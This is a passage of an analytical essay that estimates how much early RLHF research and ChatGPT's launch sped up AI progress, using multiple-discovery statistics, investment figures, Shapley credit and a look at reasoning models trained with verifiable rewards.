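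After 2017, though, almost nobody could have passed Habryka's test. A company that read OpenAI's papers and copied the method would be downstream of OpenAI, even if it would otherwise have invented the method a year later. People keen on the idea also had a reason to join the group already working on it. Irving wanted to start with RLHF when he arrived at OpenAI in mid-2017, so he might well have led such a project without Christiano. If the counterfactual removes only the 2017–2020 project, he and Anthropic's founders could still have started another.

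LaMDA is the most informative case. Google's team had a strong model, a supply of human ratings and access to OpenAI's papers, yet it did not use reinforcement learning. Perhaps the method's likely benefit was too small to justify the effort, which would mean the performance gap was small. It may also be that a capable company can leave a valuable method unused for years, in which case the delay would have been long. Or Google may have had little need for a well-behaved chatbot because it was reluctant to release one to the public.

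The gap and the delay are related, because if RLHF is much better than its substitute, competitors have more reason to find it and will probably do so sooner. Multiplying the largest plausible gap by the longest plausible delay therefore gives an estimate of the acceleration that is less likely to be right than either number alone.

Christiano's candidate for a replacement was John Schulman, who worked at OpenAI and who, Christiano wrote, "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Schulman had already supplied the reinforcement learning half of the method, as lead author of PPO and of the older algorithm that trained the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments. He would still have needed labelers and a reward model, and the earlier RLHF team had set up much of that.

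The words "something else equally good" also matter, because the delay ends when anyone reaches the same usefulness by any method. WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that Schulman worked on, learned to answer questions by browsing the web. Its best version combined imitation learning with a reward model that picked the best of several answers, without reinforcement learning. Schulman's team was clearly willing to use whatever worked. But the reward model was trained on human comparisons, so WebGPT doesn't show what the team would have done if nobody at OpenAI had pursued human feedback.

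### How often inventions have duplicates

Sociologists have studied simultaneous discovery for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection. They concluded that an invention depends more on existing knowledge than on any one inventor.

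Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that every discovery is in principle a multiple, meaning one that several people make independently, even if it seems to have a single author. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two independent discoverers and 51 involved three. The independent discoveries came within a year of each other in only about a fifth of cases, and were spread over a decade or more in about a third. So even if a discovery is inevitable, one group's work can make it arrive much earlier.

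A list of multiples can't directly tell us how common they are, since it leaves out the single discoveries. A simple model can fill the gap. Suppose that groups make a given discovery independently and at random, so that the number of groups who make it follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$:

$$P(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

The ratio of triple to double discoveries is then $\lambda/3$. Merton's counts give $51/179\approx 0.285$, so $\lambda\approx 0.85$. Among discoveries that at least one group makes, the share that more than one group makes is

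$$1-\frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda}-1}\approx 37\%.$$

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's counts with a Poisson distribution in 1963 and found a reasonable fit. The 37% is still rough, because Merton's list favors famous cases, and using his 17 quadruple discoveries instead of the doubles gives $\lambda\approx 1.33$ and a share of 52%. A general rate adds little for the basic idea of RLHF, because the work of Böhm and colleagues is a known duplicate. It is more useful for estimating whether a second company would have built an RLHF assistant, because no independent case exists.

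Historical counts also miss duplicate work that people abandoned. A researcher who learns that someone else has published the same idea may drop the project, or cite the other paper and do something slightly different. Merton gave this as a reason why many discoveries that appear to have been made only once would have been made by other people too if publication hadn't stopped them.

How many projects disappear in this way depends on how far along they were. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races to determine protein structures, using a database where scientists deposit their results before publication. Teams that lost a race were only about 2.5% less likely to publish than teams that won. But the losing teams had nearly finished when their rivals' results came out, and projects abandoned at the planning stage would never have reached the database.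 AI papers appear online within days of completion, often with code, so adopting a published method is usually easier than finishing one's own version.

Abandoned projects distort the record in two ways. They make duplicates look rarer than they were, and they make the surviving duplicates look closer together. Suppose the second group would take 24 months longer than the first on average, with gaps that follow an exponential distribution, but gives up if it has not finished within six months of the first publication. Then only 22% of the duplicates survive, and the average gap among the survivors is

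$$24-\frac{6}{e^{6/24}-1}\approx 2.9\text{ months}.$$

We therefore can't infer the typical delay from the one-month gap between FLAN and T0, or from the even shorter gap between the two summarization papers of September 2019. A Google researcher who planned in 2018 to train a chatbot on human comparisons, for example, might have read OpenAI's papers and waited, leaving no record of the plan.

### A short and a long estimate

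Anthropic's history is a rough guide to development time. With experienced staff and published methods to follow, the company took a little over a year from its founding in early 2021 to publish an RLHF-trained assistant. OpenAI's language team took about two years from its start in 2018 to reach a result that seemed ready for products. Developing a replacement without the full published method would probably have taken between one and two years, or somewhat longer.

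| | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work removed | OpenAI's 2017–2020 project | All RLHF work by safety-motivated researchers |
| Replacement | Schulman's team or another group at OpenAI | A commercial team, such as one at Google |
| Reason to start | Instruction-following models are selling, but imitation has limits | A chatbot trained by imitation embarrasses its owner in public |
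| Start | October 2021 | February 2023 |
| Development time | 18 months | 24 months |
| In use | April 2023 | February 2025 |
| Adoption delay | About 20 weeks | About 115 weeks |

The dates are judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. If Schulman's team had started in early 2021, within a year of GPT-3's release, it would have finished before ChatGPT came out, and the delay would be zero. The long estimate could also be too short, because a company might add filters after an embarrassment, as Google did with LaMDA, and do nothing more. With the 20% gap and the response of 0.1 from the earlier example, the two delays give accelerations of about three days and a little over two weeks.

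If only the 2017–2020 project were removed, a delay of less than a year seems more likely than one of two years, because several other groups could have developed the technique and only the fastest had to finish. If three groups each had an independent 50% chance of finishing within a year, the probability that at least one would do so is $1-0.5^3=87.5\%$. The true figure would be lower because the groups would be reacting to the same events and reading the same literature. Removing all the safety-motivated researchers would eliminate most of the strongest candidates, making the two-year estimate more reasonable.

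### The replaceability dilemma

If RLHF was bound to appear soon anyway, so were its safety benefits. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that his contribution must have been neutral if others would have done the work anyway, and harmful because it advanced capabilities if they would not have.

Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most contributions to science and engineering consist of this. By the commenter's logic, scaling up language models would also be neutral, since someone would have done it eventually. He also rejected the other half of the dilemma, arguing that if nobody else would have developed RLHF, both its harm and its benefits would be real and would have to be weighed against each other.

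His more specific defense was that OpenAI's team did the work before it mattered commercially. This let researchers start on the next safety problem sooner, he argued, and companies would have adopted RLHF later anyway, once it was worth money. He also thought it good to steer developers toward a clean method with an adjustable reward and away from cruder fixes.

This answer works because the head start can be longer for researchers than for products. Stiennon and colleagues published their summarization results in September 2020. In the short estimate, a replacement would have come into use in April 2023, so researchers would have had the method up to 31 months early and customers only about 20 weeks early. The same work can therefore give safety researchers a lead of years while barely affecting the pace of commercial progress.

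It is unclear whether the lead was useful. OpenAI's team did begin on the next problem. In 2021 it trained a model to summarize whole books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries, so that a person could judge each step without reading the book. This was an early test of Christiano's plan to break hard tasks into parts that people can check. But only about 5% of the model's summaries matched human-written ones in quality.

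Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with models of GPT-3's size and had started to succeed only later. He called this the most compelling argument against the project's impact, since the team could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models. His reply to the dilemma is logically sound, but a 31-month lead overstates what researchers gained, because for much of that time the models were too weak for the work it was supposed to allow. Böhm and colleagues had also published a small version of the method in 2019, and safety researchers could have built on it if OpenAI had not.

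### Shifting arguments and hindsight

Habryka objected that the defense of RLHF had changed. He said that in conversations over the previous two years, its defenders had argued that RLHF was not removing an obstacle to commercial products, rather than that others would do the work anyway. They had said it was quite plausible that nobody else would, which made their own work seem valuable. He remembered Christiano reasoning that if RLHF were a commercial bottleneck, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. He acknowledged that he might be misremembering.

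Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would go undone, only that it would have come later, "when it mattered". The claim that RLHF was no bottleneck is compatible with the claim that others would have developed it, because a method can be unimportant to sales in 2020 and attract several companies by 2023. But ChatGPT's success is some evidence against the first claim and hardly any against the second. Someone who loses confidence in the first claim and relies more on the second should become less confident in the defense as a whole, unless new evidence supports the second.

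Habryka's charge applies most strongly to anyone who used one estimate of the delay to justify the work and another to excuse its commercial effects. A researcher who thinks a technique would take five more years to appear without their work, and counts five years of safety benefit, should also count five years of commercial effects, unless there is a specific reason why companies would have been slower to use it. Christiano gave such a reason, but it would be more convincing if he or his colleagues had recorded in 2018 when they expected others to adopt the technique.

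Knowing what happened makes it hard to estimate when others would have adopted a technique. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely beforehand than those who weren't told did. RLHF now looks like an obvious step, which supports Christiano's view that someone else would have taken it. Yet most of the researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical. Although using reinforcement learning on text was obvious by then, paying people to supply the reward was not.

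Hindsight also affects Habryka's side, because a product's most distinctive ingredient can look indispensable once the product has succeeded. Neither man published a forecast in 2020 of how much RLHF would improve a chatbot or when a second company would adopt it. In the formula for acceleration, hindsight probably makes the performance gap look too large and the adoption delay too short. These errors partly cancel when multiplied, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

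## Turning a difference in usefulness into weeks of progress

Suppose we knew that RLHF made assistants 20% more useful than imitation learning did, and that others would have needed another 50 weeks to adopt it. To calculate how much RLHF sped up AI progress, we would still need $s$, the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% gain in usefulness. The usual argument for a positive $s$ is that a more useful product earns more, which attracts investment that pays for research, and the research produces capabilities earlier.

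Nobody has measured $s$ directly, but it helps to split it in two:

$$s=q\times e.$$

Here $q$ is the percentage by which investment rises for each 1% gain in usefulness, and $e$ is the percentage by which progress speeds up for each 1% rise in investment. The earlier examples used $s=0.1$. If $e=0.5$, that implies $q=0.2$, so a 20% gap in usefulness raises investment by 4%.

### From a useful product to a research budget

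Companies collect only a small part of the value their users get. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes experiments in which researchers asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. The answers imply a benefit of \$172 billion a year by early 2026, far more than companies earned from these users. The average answer was \$125 but the median was only \$11.40, so a minority of users get most of the benefit. An improvement could therefore bring in a lot of revenue if heavy users depend on it, but may bring in almost none if only casual users enjoy it.

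Investors commit money before revenue arrives. In 2025 they put \$170.9 billion into privately held generative AI companies, according to Stanford HAI. That is nearly four times the combined annualized revenue of about \$45 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral had reached by early 2026. Investors were paying for profits they expected later, and one convincing demonstration can change such expectations within weeks, so a free chatbot could shift billions of dollars of investment before it had earned much.

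Expectations can also fall quickly, which makes $q$ unstable. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined \$900 billion in market value after they reported their results in October 2026, although Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributed the fall to worry about the cost of AI. A gain in usefulness that would have prompted a rush of investment in 2023 might have had little effect that week.

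Much of the money spent on AI computing doesn't go to research. According to Stanford HAI's figures, OpenAI spent \$16.3 billion on computing in 2025, about half on research and half on serving customers. The share that goes to research is probably lower across the industry. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is used for something other than frontier models.

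The evidence is thinnest on how much faster progress gets when research budgets grow. Doubling a budget doesn't double the number of good researchers, and larger teams duplicate one another's experiments. Christiano said he could give only a rough conversion because of diminishing returns, the importance of skilled people, and how fast investment was already growing. Setting $e$ to 0.5 is a convenient assumption, and nobody has good grounds for ruling out 0.25 or 1.

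### The \$10 billion guess

Habryka guessed the investment directly, without estimating revenue. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He put its effect as equivalent to about \$10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. He doubted that the launch had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, and asked Habryka how much investment in AI he thought there was.

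Much of the argument between Habryka and Christiano was about what to count as AI investment. Habryka guessed a total of \$200–500 billion for 2023, with about \$100 billion going to start-ups and other new organizations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. \$10 billion is 2–5% of that total. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower category, and said he was probably happy to agree once he saw how broad Habryka's was.

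The guess about start-ups was very good. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put private investment in AI companies at \$96 billion for 2023. Adding mergers, minority stakes and public offerings brought the total to \$189 billion. But this total isn't comparable to Habryka's, because it leaves out what Google and Microsoft spent on their own AI work and includes mergers, in which much of the money goes to a company's previous owners rather than to research.

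Spending inside the large companies is harder to estimate. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure was far too high. If each of four companies invested \$50 billion, and spent \$600,000 on equipment for every \$300,000 salary, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. This commenter guessed \$50 billion for the major companies combined. The weak point in this argument is the assumed ratio of equipment to salaries, since data centers cost enormous sums but employ few people.

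According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, capital expenditure (capex, spending on buildings and equipment) at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since March 2023 and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. At that growth rate, the 2023 figure would be roughly \$170 billion. This includes spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing but excludes researchers' pay. Adding the start-ups' spending suggests a total in the lower half of Habryka's range, and \$10 billion would be about 4–5% of that total.

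Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT added \$10 billion in investment is believable but uncertain. Stanford HAI reported that funding for generative AI nearly octupled in 2023 to \$25.2 billion, an increase of about \$22 billion, and his figure would be a little under half of that increase. Yet private investment in AI as a whole fell that year. The fall doesn't refute his estimate, because it might have been larger without ChatGPT, but it suggests that investors moved some of the money from other kinds of AI. The statistics are also too imprecise to detect an effect of this size. By 2026 Stanford HAI had revised total corporate investment in 2023 from \$189 billion to \$201 billion, and that \$12 billion change is larger than the effect Habryka was trying to estimate.

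Later spending far exceeded \$10 billion. Corporate investment reached \$582 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than \$210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and the companies' guidance for the year came to \$720–740 billion. The investment and capital expenditure figures overlap because AI companies use investors' money to rent the data centers, so the two can't be added. If ChatGPT caused even a twentieth of this spending, Habryka's estimate was several times too low.

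The timing fits that explanation. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reports that quarterly capital expenditure by the operators of the largest data centers grew by almost 180% in the three years after ChatGPT's launch. John Dinsdale, the firm's chief analyst, told CIO Dive that the strongest growth came after the launch, when "AI fever took hold". But Epoch AI measures much the same surge from the release of GPT-4, less than four months later. Annual and quarterly totals can't show which of two launches so close together started the boom, or whether it would have started without either.

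### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. The second figure is easy to check. If investment rises for one year and progress responds half as strongly, the acceleration is

$$52\times 0.02\times 0.5\approx 0.5\text{ weeks}\qquad\text{to}\qquad 52\times 0.05\times 0.5=1.3\text{ weeks}.$$

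Computing power gives a separate check on the longer-lasting increase. The world's total capacity in AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. If capacity is permanently 2–5% higher than it would have been, it reaches any given level earlier by

$$365\times\frac{\ln 1.02}{\ln 3.3}\approx 6\text{ days}\qquad\text{to}\qquad 365\times\frac{\ln 1.05}{\ln 3.3}\approx 15\text{ days}.$$

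Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a slower rate for new chips. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the head start is 8 to 19 days. Both ranges are close to Christiano's one to two weeks.

The two methods give different results when investment stays higher for years. If the extra investment makes progress faster, the lead keeps growing, and three years of it produce three times the lead that one year does. If the extra investment only buys more chips at each date, the lead levels off at a week or two. The true lead is probably in between, because money also pays for ideas and training that later work builds on.

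Christiano estimated that the launch as a whole sped up progress by one to four weeks. He thought ChatGPT had sped things up in ways that don't appear in the investment figures, and suggested that new people entering the field might matter more than the money. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he thought the investment ChatGPT attracted would hasten AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to competition between companies.

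Habryka's multiplier rests on a guess that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on research aimed at it. Let $a$ be the share of ordinary AI investment that pays for such research, and $b$ the share of the money ChatGPT attracted. The multiplier is then

$$m=\frac{b+0.1(1-b)}{a+0.1(1-a)}.$$

If $a$ is 10%, a multiplier of three requires $b$ to be 52%, and a multiplier of five requires 94%. OpenAI divided its computing budget evenly in 2025, which is much closer to 52%. If $a$ was as high as 25%, the multiplier could not exceed 3.1 even if every dollar ChatGPT attracted went into AGI research. A multiplier of two or three is therefore easier to defend than five. But the same reasoning supports Habryka on another point. When investors move a dollar from an AI application to an AGI company, total investment stays the same but progress still speeds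 up, so there could have been a real effect even though private investment fell in 2023.

Multiplying 0.5–1.3 weeks by three to five gives between 1.6 and 6.5 weeks. The race would have to account for the rest of Habryka's 8–16 weeks, or roughly six to ten weeks. A one-in-ten chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by 60 weeks would add six weeks to the average, even if the race made no difference otherwise. If Habryka reasoned this way, a few extreme cases pull his average up, and he could consistently think that the most likely effect was much smaller. Christiano's range may be closer to a typical case. If so, they disagreed less than it appears from their numbers.

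Habryka also expected a race to make regulation harder, which would add to the acceleration. Another participant thought a race might make regulation easier, since dominant companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. In that case the race could have slowed progress a little.

Christiano's strongest objection was that the \$10 billion of investment in 2023 would eventually have arrived without ChatGPT. He expected GPT-4 to have the same effect if ChatGPT had not. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the extra money came in at \$10 billion a year and GPT-4 would have attracted all of it from mid-March, ChatGPT is responsible for only 15 weeks of it, or under \$3 billion, and the acceleration falls to between one and three days.

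This is too low if the launch moved the whole boom forward. Imagine that without ChatGPT every later stage of investment would have come 15 weeks later. With spending growing by 70% a year, a lead of 15 weeks means about 16.5% more spending at any given date, since $1.7^{15/52}\approx 1.165$. The effect on computing power is smaller than 15 weeks because chips improve every year whoever invests. At a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, 16.5% more capacity is worth

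$$52\times\frac{\ln 1.165}{\ln 3.3}\approx 6.7\text{ weeks}.$$

The acceleration is about three weeks if computing power accounts for half of AI progress and the other half comes from better algorithms that would have arrived at the same time anyway. A head start of this kind therefore speeds up progress by three to seven weeks, which falls between the two men's estimates. To reach 16 weeks through spending on chips alone, we would have to assume that the boom would not otherwise have started until well after GPT-4.

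The lead may also have shrunk since. Business Standard pointed out that by October 2026 the four largest spenders could no longer pay for their plans from their own profits, and Fitzgerald reported that Microsoft had cut its planned spending by \$5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. If every company eventually runs into limits on cash, power or construction, an industry that started 15 weeks later can catch up while the leader waits. Christiano's view that an overhang would undo much of any delay leads to the same conclusion.

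### Christiano's estimate for his own work

Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own years at OpenAI doesn't depend on investment. It is based on a few tenths of a percent, which is about three days if he meant 0.2% of the four years and about seven if he meant 0.5%.

He also placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but outside the top ten. The two guesses can be compared if we assume a pattern common in creative work, in which a person's contribution is inversely proportional to their rank. With 10,000 people in the field, the share of the person at rank $k$ is

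$$\frac{1/k}{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10{,}000}}\approx\frac{1}{9.8\,k}.$$

The tenth person then contributes 1%, the thirtieth 0.34% and the hundredth 0.1%. His estimate of a few tenths of a percent fits a rank of about 30, and assuming 100,000 people instead barely changes this. The agreement shows only that his guesses are consistent with each other. The estimate may also overstate the acceleration, since colleagues would have taken over some of the work of anyone who left.

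A lead of a few days gained in 2020 can shrink if AI progress later speeds up. If progress is now twice as fast as it was then, developers would make up four days' worth of 2020 progress in two. This is one reason why work done long before powerful AI arrives may change its arrival date by less than it seemed to at the time.

### Dividing the credit

Christiano later partly withdrew his complaint that effects as large as Habryka's \$10 billion would add up to far more than there was to explain. Habryka first tried to show that they would not. He guessed that AI investment varied by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on whether products succeeded. That left \$50–125 billion for products to explain, of which ChatGPT's \$10 billion would take 8–20%. (The 50% was reasonable. In Stanford HAI's revised figures, investment fell by 30% in 2022 and 21% in 2023,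 then rose by 26% and 130%.)

Christiano then pointed out, in Habryka's defense, that this was the wrong sum. Variances have to add up to the total, and effect sizes don't. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by \$10 billion, the total variance in squared billions is

$$100\times 10^2=10{,}000=100^2,$$

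so investment has a standard deviation of \$100 billion. The effects themselves add up to \$1,000 billion, ten times as much, but in any one year most of the pushes cancel out. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the mathematics "a bit wrong".

The correction makes his estimate easier to accept. An effect of \$10 billion accounts for $(10/50)^2=4\%$ of the variance if products cause a standard deviation of \$50 billion, and 0.6% if they cause one of \$125 billion. Dozens of products could therefore be as important as ChatGPT, but only if their effects are independent. If a good year for OpenAI is usually also a good year for Google and for chip makers, their effects reinforce each other and fewer products could be that important. Even then, the correction can show only that \$10 billion is possible, which is much weaker than evidence that it is right.

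Credits can also add up to more than the total when several causes are all necessary, as a well-behaved model and an open chat window may have been for ChatGPT's launch. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to the total. His method adds the contributors one at a time, credits each with the amount by which it raises the result, and then averages each one's credit over every possible order.

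With two contributors there are only two orders. Write $v$ for the investment that each combination attracts. The Shapley value of RLHF is

$$\phi_{\text{RLHF}}=\tfrac12\,v(\text{RLHF alone})+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{window alone})\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the counterfactual credit, meaning what would be lost if RLHF alone were missing. The table compares the two measures in three invented cases. In each, RLHF and the chat window together attract \$10 billion.

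| RLHF without the window | Window with an imitation-trained model | Counterfactual credit (RLHF, window) | Shapley value (RLHF, window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 | \$0 | \$10 billion, \$10 billion | \$5 billion, \$5 billion |
| \$1 billion | \$8 billion | \$2 billion, \$9 billion | \$1.5 billion, \$8.5 billion |
| \$10 billion | \$10 billion | \$0, \$0 | \$5 billion, \$5 billion |

The counterfactual credits for two pieces of work add up to twice the total if both were needed to attract the money, and to zero if either would have been enough, even though the money was clearly attracted by at least one of them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may be an example of the second case, if each could have started the boom without the other.

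A researcher deciding whether to work on RLHF needs the counterfactual credit, because it measures how the world would differ if they did something else. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing praise or blame afterwards, but it depends on how we list the contributors. If the launch needed RLHF, a chat window and free access, RLHF gets a third of the credit. If we count the window and free access as a single contribution by the product team, RLHF gets half, even though its role hasn't changed. An acceleration is the difference between two courses of events, so only the counterfactual credit belongs in the calculation.

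### RLHF's share of the effect

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano expected a chatbot trained on good dialogues to have had a very similar effect, which implies a share close to zero. A tenth is a generous figure for his view. Applying both shares to the estimates for the launch gives the following:

| Effect of launching ChatGPT | If RLHF's share is a tenth | If RLHF's share is half |
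|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.3 weeks (2–5% more investment for a year) | 0.4–0.9 days | 2–5 days |
| 1–4 weeks (Christiano) | 0.7–3 days | 4–14 days |
| 8–16 weeks (Habryka) | 6–11 days | 4–8 weeks |

The highest figure is about 150 times the lowest. To see where the difference comes from, write the acceleration in days as

$$A=365\times Y\times x\times e\times m\times \rho,$$

where $x$ is the rise in investment, $Y$ the number of years it lasts, $e$ the response of progress to investment, $m$ Habryka's multiplier and $\rho$ RLHF's share. Reasonable people could put each input anywhere in the ranges below. Setting all five to the middle of their ranges (the geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply) gives an acceleration of seven days. The third column shows what happens when one input moves from its lowest value to its highest and the others stay put.

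| Input | Range | Acceleration in days | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in investment, $x$ | 2% to 5% | 4 to 11 | 7% |
| Years it lasts, $Y$ | 1 to 3 | 4 to 12 | 10% |
| Response of progress, $e$ | 0.25 to 1 | 4 to 14 | 16% |
| Multiplier, $m$ | 1 to 5 | 3 to 16 | 22% |
| RLHF's share, $\rho$ | 10% to 100% | 2 to 22 | 45% |

The last column uses the rule that Christiano invoked. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if the inputs are independent, their variances on the logarithmic scale add up to the total variance. The same rule combines the five ranges into one of about one day to six weeks. Setting every input to its lowest value would give about four hours, and setting every input to its highest would give nine months, but all five are very unlikely to be at the same extreme.

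The estimate depends most on RLHF's share, which is also the only input that could reasonably be zero. The size of the rise in investment, which Habryka and Christiano discussed at greatest length, affects it least. Even perfect statistics on AI investment in 2023 would barely reduce the uncertainty. If OpenAI had given half its visitors a chatbot trained without RLHF, the results would have removed almost half of it.

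The ranges are judgments, and different ones would change the ranking. Someone certain that RLHF accounts for between a tenth and a half of ChatGPT's effect would find the multiplier just as important. Someone who takes the race between companies seriously would add a small chance of a much larger effect, which none of the five inputs covers. For a 20% gap, multiplying the gap, the delay and the response gave between three days and a little over two weeks, so two quite different methods give estimates of days or weeks. The methods aren't fully independent, because both assume that progress responds only weakly to a gain in usefulness or investment. If that assumption is badly wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

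## Later effects: from human feedback to reasoning models

Christiano and Habryka's debate in early 2023 was mainly about chatbots. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. If early RLHF led to reasoning models even a few months sooner, the later spillovers ($L$ in the formula for acceleration) could be larger than the direct effect through ChatGPT.

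### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the human judges in RLHF. It compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes this method from RLHF by its judge, which is a program rather than a trained model.

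In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. They started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no demonstrations. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. They rewarded each solution for a correct final answer and for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format, but not for the content of the reasoning.

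Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If solution $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, ignoring the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one $-0.58$. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

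This makes the method depend heavily on the base model. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, at least one of its 16 solutions is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This probability is 1.6% if $p$ is 0.1%, 15% if $p$ is 1%, and 81% if $p$ is 10%. Developers who tried GRPO on hard problems with a weak model would mostly have wasted their computing power.

DeepSeek's base model was strong enough, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek named the result R1-Zero. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company trained a more polished model, R1, using some demonstrations and two further rounds of reinforcement learning.

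### How much reinforcement learning added

DeepSeek also sold an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model. Comparing DeepSeek's own results for V3 and R1 gives a measure of what training for reasoning added.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
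| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 88.5% | 90.8% |

The largest gains came in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answer quickly. Software repair improved less, and Guo and colleagues had done little reinforcement learning on it because each check took so long. Some of R1's advantage also came from imitation learning on about 800,000 filtered examples. R1-Zero's result is clearer evidence that reinforcement learning alone could produce most of the gain in mathematics.

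The computing power for R1-Zero and R1 together cost about \$294,000, assuming a rental price of \$2 per chip-hour. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it is small for a company that could train the base model.

How much reinforcement learning contributed to the strongest models of 2026 is much harder to judge. A new model may have a better base model, more reinforcement learning and more training data written by earlier models, and its final scores don't separate these. Spending is a poor guide too. Verma cites a report from the team behind Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which found that a form of distillation reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing power that reinforcement learning needed. DeepSeek's figures are evidence that reinforcement learning had a large effect on mathematics and programming contests in 2025, but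 they can't be turned into a percentage of all AI progress in 2026.

### Many attempts instead of training

One possible substitute for reinforcement learning is to let the base model try each problem many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each model $k$ attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure known as pass@$k$.

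The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers ruled out lucky guesses by reading the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved. For 24 of them, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning made models more reliable at things they could already do, much as OpenAI had said of InstructGPT.

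Suppose a base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each AIME problem. Nine attempts would then include a correct one 78% of the time, about as often as R1-Zero succeeds in one. In practice it would take more than nine, because some problems are far harder than others. The user would also have to recognize the correct solution. A programmer with good tests can do that, but most people asking a question can't. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

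Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that trained models do worse with many attempts but dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training, its estimated chance of failing 256 times in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac78\right)^{256}\approx 1.4\times10^{-15}.$$

By this measure the model cannot improve further on that problem, but more training still narrows the range of solutions it tries. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, accuracy with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

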